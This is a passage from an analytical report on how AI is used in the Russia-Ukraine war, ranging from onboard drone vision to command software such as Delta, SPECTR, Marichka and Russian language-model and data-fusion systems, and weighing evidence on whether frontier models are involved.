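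President Zelensky has called for limits on such weapons. In September 2025 he said, according to the website of the President of Ukraine, "We need global rules – now – for how AI can be used in weapons." On 23 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly there was a real likelihood that "artificial intelligence, and not only people, will start making decisions on the battlefield" as early as the following year. He added, "We need peace before we reach that point." The 2026 quotations are translated from the Ukrainian text in *Зеленський: ШІ може почати ухвалювати рішення на війні вже наступного року* (Ульяненко, 2026), published by the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

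A French version in *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine* (2026) speaks of "une réelle possibilité" (a real possibility), so Zelensky was not necessarily predicting that this would probably happen. ZN.UA's *Зеленський: мир потрібен до того, як ШІ почне сам вирішувати долю війни* (2026) reports that he also spoke of autonomous weapons already being tested on Ukrainians. He could therefore have meant that a practice now limited to a few systems would become widespread, or that AI would take over decisions beyond those of a single drone. Either meaning could explain why he gave the warning more than a year after HUR had credited the V2U with choosing its own targets.

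A single drone would not need a frontier model to choose its own targets. A vision network from 2020 can pick out a vehicle and trigger an attack, while a far more capable model in a data centre may only advise an officer who makes every decision, so the kind of model doesn't determine the degree of human control. In this war, small models may even make it easier to remove the operator, because they fit on cheap drones that have to keep working after they lose their link.

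## Analytics platforms and language models behind the front

The strongest argument against the claim that AI in Ukraine's war is narrow onboard vision rather than frontier AI is the software used behind the front. In command posts and data centres, software searches video for targets, sorts intercepted messages and helps officers plan, often before anyone launches an attack drone. Some of this software does not involve vision, and some of it runs on general-purpose language models.

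| System | Task | Kind of model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers (Ukraine) | Finds military equipment in video | Computer vision | In use |
| Zvook (Ukraine) | Identifies aircraft by sound | Audio recognition | In use |
| Griselda (Ukraine) | Transcribes and links intercepted speech and messages | Speech and text models | In use |
| Palantir's platforms (Ukraine) | Combine and analyse data | Not specified | In use |
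| Delta assistant (Ukraine) | Answers questions about using Delta | Probably a language model | Open to all Delta users |
| SPECTR (Ukraine) | Answers questions about combat data and recommends plans | Chatbot, model not specified | On trial with combat units |
| Marichka (Ukraine) | Estimates losses and compares plans | Similar to ChatGPT in use, model secret | Tried on test data |
| Defence ministry reference system (Russia) | Searches and summarises legal texts | Large language model | In use at headquarters |
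| Data-fusion systems (Russia) | Recommend targets and weapons | Not specified | Partly in combat trials |

### Searching drone video on a server

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes Delta in use. Coloured frames on live drone video mark Russian equipment in green and Ukrainian forces in blue, with orange where friend and foe are hard to tell apart. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer logged the coordinates and a marker appeared on the map of every unit nearby. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

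Avengers, a computer-vision platform from the defence ministry's Innovation Center, works inside Vezha, Delta's video module, and looks for enemy equipment. In 2025 it could identify about 70 percent of the equipment in video streams and took 2.2 seconds to detect an object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Denys Shmyhal, the defence minister at the time, gave the same numbers in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon*, but called the 70 percent "recognition accuracy".

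Those are different measures. Suppose 100 Russian vehicles appear in a day's video. If the software marks 70 of them, along with 70 wrecks, decoys and bushes, it has found 70 percent of the equipment, but half its marks are wrong. If it makes only ten marks and seven are right, its marks are 70 percent accurate, but it has missed 93 vehicles. Neither version of the figure comes with a false-alarm rate, which an analyst would want to know before trusting the software's marks.

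A detection time of 2.2 seconds is quick enough for a map but far too slow for steering a drone on its final approach.

The main benefit so far is less time spent watching video. Analysts save up to 90 percent of the time they used to spend searching images and video for targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*. This is a best case. Analysts who look only at what Avengers has marked will save the most time, but if it still misses three vehicles in ten, they will miss them too. Odessa Journal reports 12,000 automatic detections a week from drones and fixed cameras, though some could be the same vehicle filmed more than once.

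Small models make sense on servers too. Unmanned systems along the front generate more than 50,000 video streams a month. If the average stream lasted an hour, checking just one frame per second would mean analysing 180 million pictures a month, and a very large model would need a lot of computing power for each one. A team that uses several small models can also retrain only the one that recognises artillery when Russia changes its camouflage.

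Avengers therefore counts against the claim that the AI is onboard, but it is still narrow vision AI. The boundary between onboard and offboard AI is not very firm, because the same footage helps to build the models that drones carry. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, said manufacturers get combat data through two main channels, the Avengers programme and the Brave1 Dataroom. The government opened the Dataroom in 2026 as a secure environment where companies train and test military models on realistic data.

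Delta saves time by showing a target to every unit at once, whether a person or a neural network spotted it, so it is easy to give AI too much credit for what the system does. It began as a shared digital map, which a volunteer group called Aerorosvidka built to replace a chain of radio calls. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five.

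Russia made a similar gain with Glaz/Groza, which Bondar describes in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks once. The software takes the coordinates from the drone's telemetry, calculates the aim from stored artillery firing tables and passes it to the gun crew. After the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and the software corrects the aim. None of these steps requires AI, and together they cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

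Zvook identifies aircraft by their sound, so it is neither vision-based nor onboard. It is still narrow AI, because telling a cruise missile from a lorry by sound is a single task, like telling a tank from a lorry by shape.

### Intercepted messages and Palantir

Griselda, another Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted speech and links it to other messages. If one soldier mentions a fuel delivery and another names the village hours later, such software can connect the two for an analyst. Bondar reported that extracting intelligence from text and sound took 99 percent less human labour, a figure estimated by Griselda's founder. The estimate does not cover accuracy, and slang, code words and poor reception all make mistakes likely.

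Griselda's work is neither visual nor onboard. Whether it is narrow depends on which models it uses. A speech recogniser that only transcribes speech is a narrow model, and so is a program trained to pick names and places out of sentences. But a large language model could also do the second job, along with many others, so the task alone doesn't show whether the model is narrow.

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is even harder to classify. It has worked with Ukraine since shortly after the full-scale invasion and did much of its early work for free, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*. Ukraine uses its platforms for data fusion, combining different kinds of information about the same thing, such as a satellite image, a radio intercept and a drone video of one missile launcher. *Як Palantir перетворила дані з полів боїв в Україні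 на "мозок"* (Шевченко, 2026), an article about a CNN report, calls the result the "brain" of Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia.

Much of data fusion is matching places, times and identities, which databases and statistical models can do without a language model. TechRadar writes that Palantir controls part of the "reasoning layer" of Ukraine's military software, but it doesn't name a model. Palantir sells tools that let customers run language models on their own data, so it is quite possible that Ukrainian officers use them, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a language model helps choose targets for these strikes. Palantir's role is good evidence that important AI runs far from the drone, though we can infer little from it about what kind of AI that is.

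### Language models in Ukrainian headquarters

The Delta assistant, the most widely available chatbot in Ukraine's command software, answers questions about how to use Delta. The ministry opened it to all users in 2026. A soldier can ask how to draw a route on the map and receive instructions with pictures, but the assistant doesn't choose the route. It uses only sources that the ministry has designated. It handles about a quarter of the questions users submit through Delta's web widget, and requests to the support team through that channel have fallen by about 27 percent. The ministry doesn't say what model the assistant uses, but answering free-form questions from documentation is a typical task for a language model.

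SPECTR, which Tsvok's centre is developing, is much closer to the fighting. Méheut and Konovalova call it "essentially a chatbot for the battlefield". It connects to Delta and other software and answers questions about the data they hold. In late August 2026, commanders were due to start testing it soon for planning attacks. A month later, several combat units were trying it out, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. It is meant to find patterns in combat data, recommend courses of action, anticipate Russian moves and take over routine headquarters paperwork.

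If SPECTR works, it will be hard to describe Ukraine's military AI as mostly narrow vision. A commander could ask which howitzers in a sector are still firing, have the software check each one's history in Delta, and then ask which to attack first. Finding the active howitzers mostly requires looking up records, but choosing which to attack first takes judgement, and a language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong. The trials have not yet produced public results on how often this happens.

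SPECTR can also run locally on devices designed for sensitive data. That is easier with an open-weight model, or one the centre trained itself, than with a frontier model that its developer offers only through a data centre. This only hints at SPECTR's design, because some developers install closed models on customers' own machines.

Marichka, a planning aid for brigades and larger formations, is at an earlier stage. The Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented it on 22 July 2026. Commanders of regiments and brigades now work through about 20 documents and take 6 to 12 hours to prepare a decision, and the institute hopes to cut that time to a few minutes. korabelov.info's *A ChatGPT analogue* reports that Marichka resembles ChatGPT in how people use it but will run on a closed military network. It is meant to check incoming information, compare the strength of the two sides,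 estimate losses and supplies, and show possible plans on an interactive map, but the commander still makes the decision.

So far Marichka has completed its tasks on test data. Its developers still had to secure its communication channels and load real orders, starting with documents for official use and those marked "secret". Its specifications are also secret, so its resemblance to ChatGPT may be superficial. Marichka could use a language model to handle questions and ordinary formulas to calculate force ratios and expected losses, which staff officers calculated long before language models existed.

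Ukraine has had trouble with this kind of software before. The military ordered a headquarters command system called Dzvin in 2016 and froze the project in 2021 after disputes over cost, deadlines and ownership. TechRadar contrasts Dzvin with Delta, which grew out of a reconnaissance unit's immediate needs. Marichka comes from a research institute, and its makers haven't said whether it will connect to Delta.

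General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, made a broader claim in May 2026, telling the Drone Autonomy 2026 conference that Ukraine's military had started to build AI agents into its command software. An AI agent is a program that uses a model, now usually a language model, to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, comparing the results and filling in a report. Lebedenko's statement is the clearest official sign that general-purpose AI has entered Ukrainian command work. But in TechRadar's account he names no system, task or unit, and the work he describes could be no more than a trial. When he spoke about Marichka in July, his examples of AI already in use were drones, radars and weapon control systems.

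Tsvok told LB.ua in June that AI was already working well on large datasets, "particularly in operational planning". He didn't say what kind of AI this was. He said his centre, which is in charge of the programme, was still working out with military units how to measure AI's contribution.

### Russia's language models and strike planning

The Russian military's ratings of its own AI fit well with the claim that AI in this war is narrow onboard vision rather than frontier AI. Bondar's paper for CSIS reports that Russian assessments put image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technology readiness, and language processing at only 1 to 3. On this scale, 1 is basic research, 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions and 9 is a system proven in operation.

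Bondar explains the gap convincingly. Target recognition software can be trained on plenty of combat footage, and the result of a strike is soon clear. Language software has to capture meaning and intent in Russian military documents, and it needs certification before it can handle secret ones. No certified system was in operational use when she wrote. There is demand for such software, since Russian commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

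The language rating is out of date for at least one kind of work. In November 2026 Dmitry Shcherbinin, a Russian deputy defence minister, said that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies had access to a reference system based on a large language model. According to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026), the system searches legislation, summarises it and prepares short briefing notes. It runs on the ministry's own network and can handle documents for official use. The next step is to add the ministry's orders and manuals so that the model can look up relevant passages before it answers. In July, Shcherbinin had told a ministry meeting that command bodies were using the system in their daily work, Российская газета reported.

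He runs the digital programme and has reason to present it as a success. But his claim that a legal search tool has 2,000 users is believable. It contradicts the idea that Russian military AI is all computer vision, though it doesn't show that a language model plans attacks.

It is also unclear which model the ministry uses. The summary of Bondar's CSIS paper states as fact that Russian developers adapt Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use. In the body of the paper, Bondar cites trends in the Russian job market, where large companies favour Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT while start-ups and research groups choose open-weight ones, and infers that the military "will likely" use the same tools. The inference is reasonable, but job advertisements from civilian companies are weaker evidence than a captured computer. The summary's list also includes YOLO, the family of vision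 models that the V2U reportedly uses, so the evidence of military use is stronger for vision models than for language models.

Even if the Russian military runs Llama or Qwen, it may not be using frontier AI. Open-weight models come in many sizes, and an organisation with limited hardware will often choose a small or older one. A model that was once frontier also loses that status as better ones appear. But even a small open-weight language model is general-purpose. The same model can summarise a law and draft an order, which a tank detector can't do.

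Russia is also building an equivalent of Delta. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their country was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in this kind of software. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that by September 2026 all six Russian force groupings were using at least part of Svod, a set of digital services that lets units share targets and other information. He stressed that Svod informs soldiers and does not command troops automatically. He also accused Ukraine, without offering evidence, of using neural networks and "multi-agent systems" against Russian computer resources, which would be a very different military use of AI from anything on a drone.

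Other Russian systems go further than Svod. Shcherbinin said that Russia was introducing software comparable to the products of Palantir and the American arms company Anduril, and that part of it was in combat trials. According to Коммерсантъ, the software combines satellite reconnaissance, open sources and other data into a constantly updated picture, in which AI identifies objects and the links between them. It can also recommend what to strike and with which weapon, taking into account speed, range, accuracy and cost.

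Shcherbinin's description lends some support to the concern about AI in Russian strike planning that a Ukrainian air defence commander had raised with Reuters in April 2026, in a story that Hiru News republished. Planning a large attack means choosing routes around air defences and timing slow drones and fast missiles to arrive together. Conventional optimisation software can do much of this, and a language model could help officers write and compare the plans. Neither account specifies which of these Russia uses.
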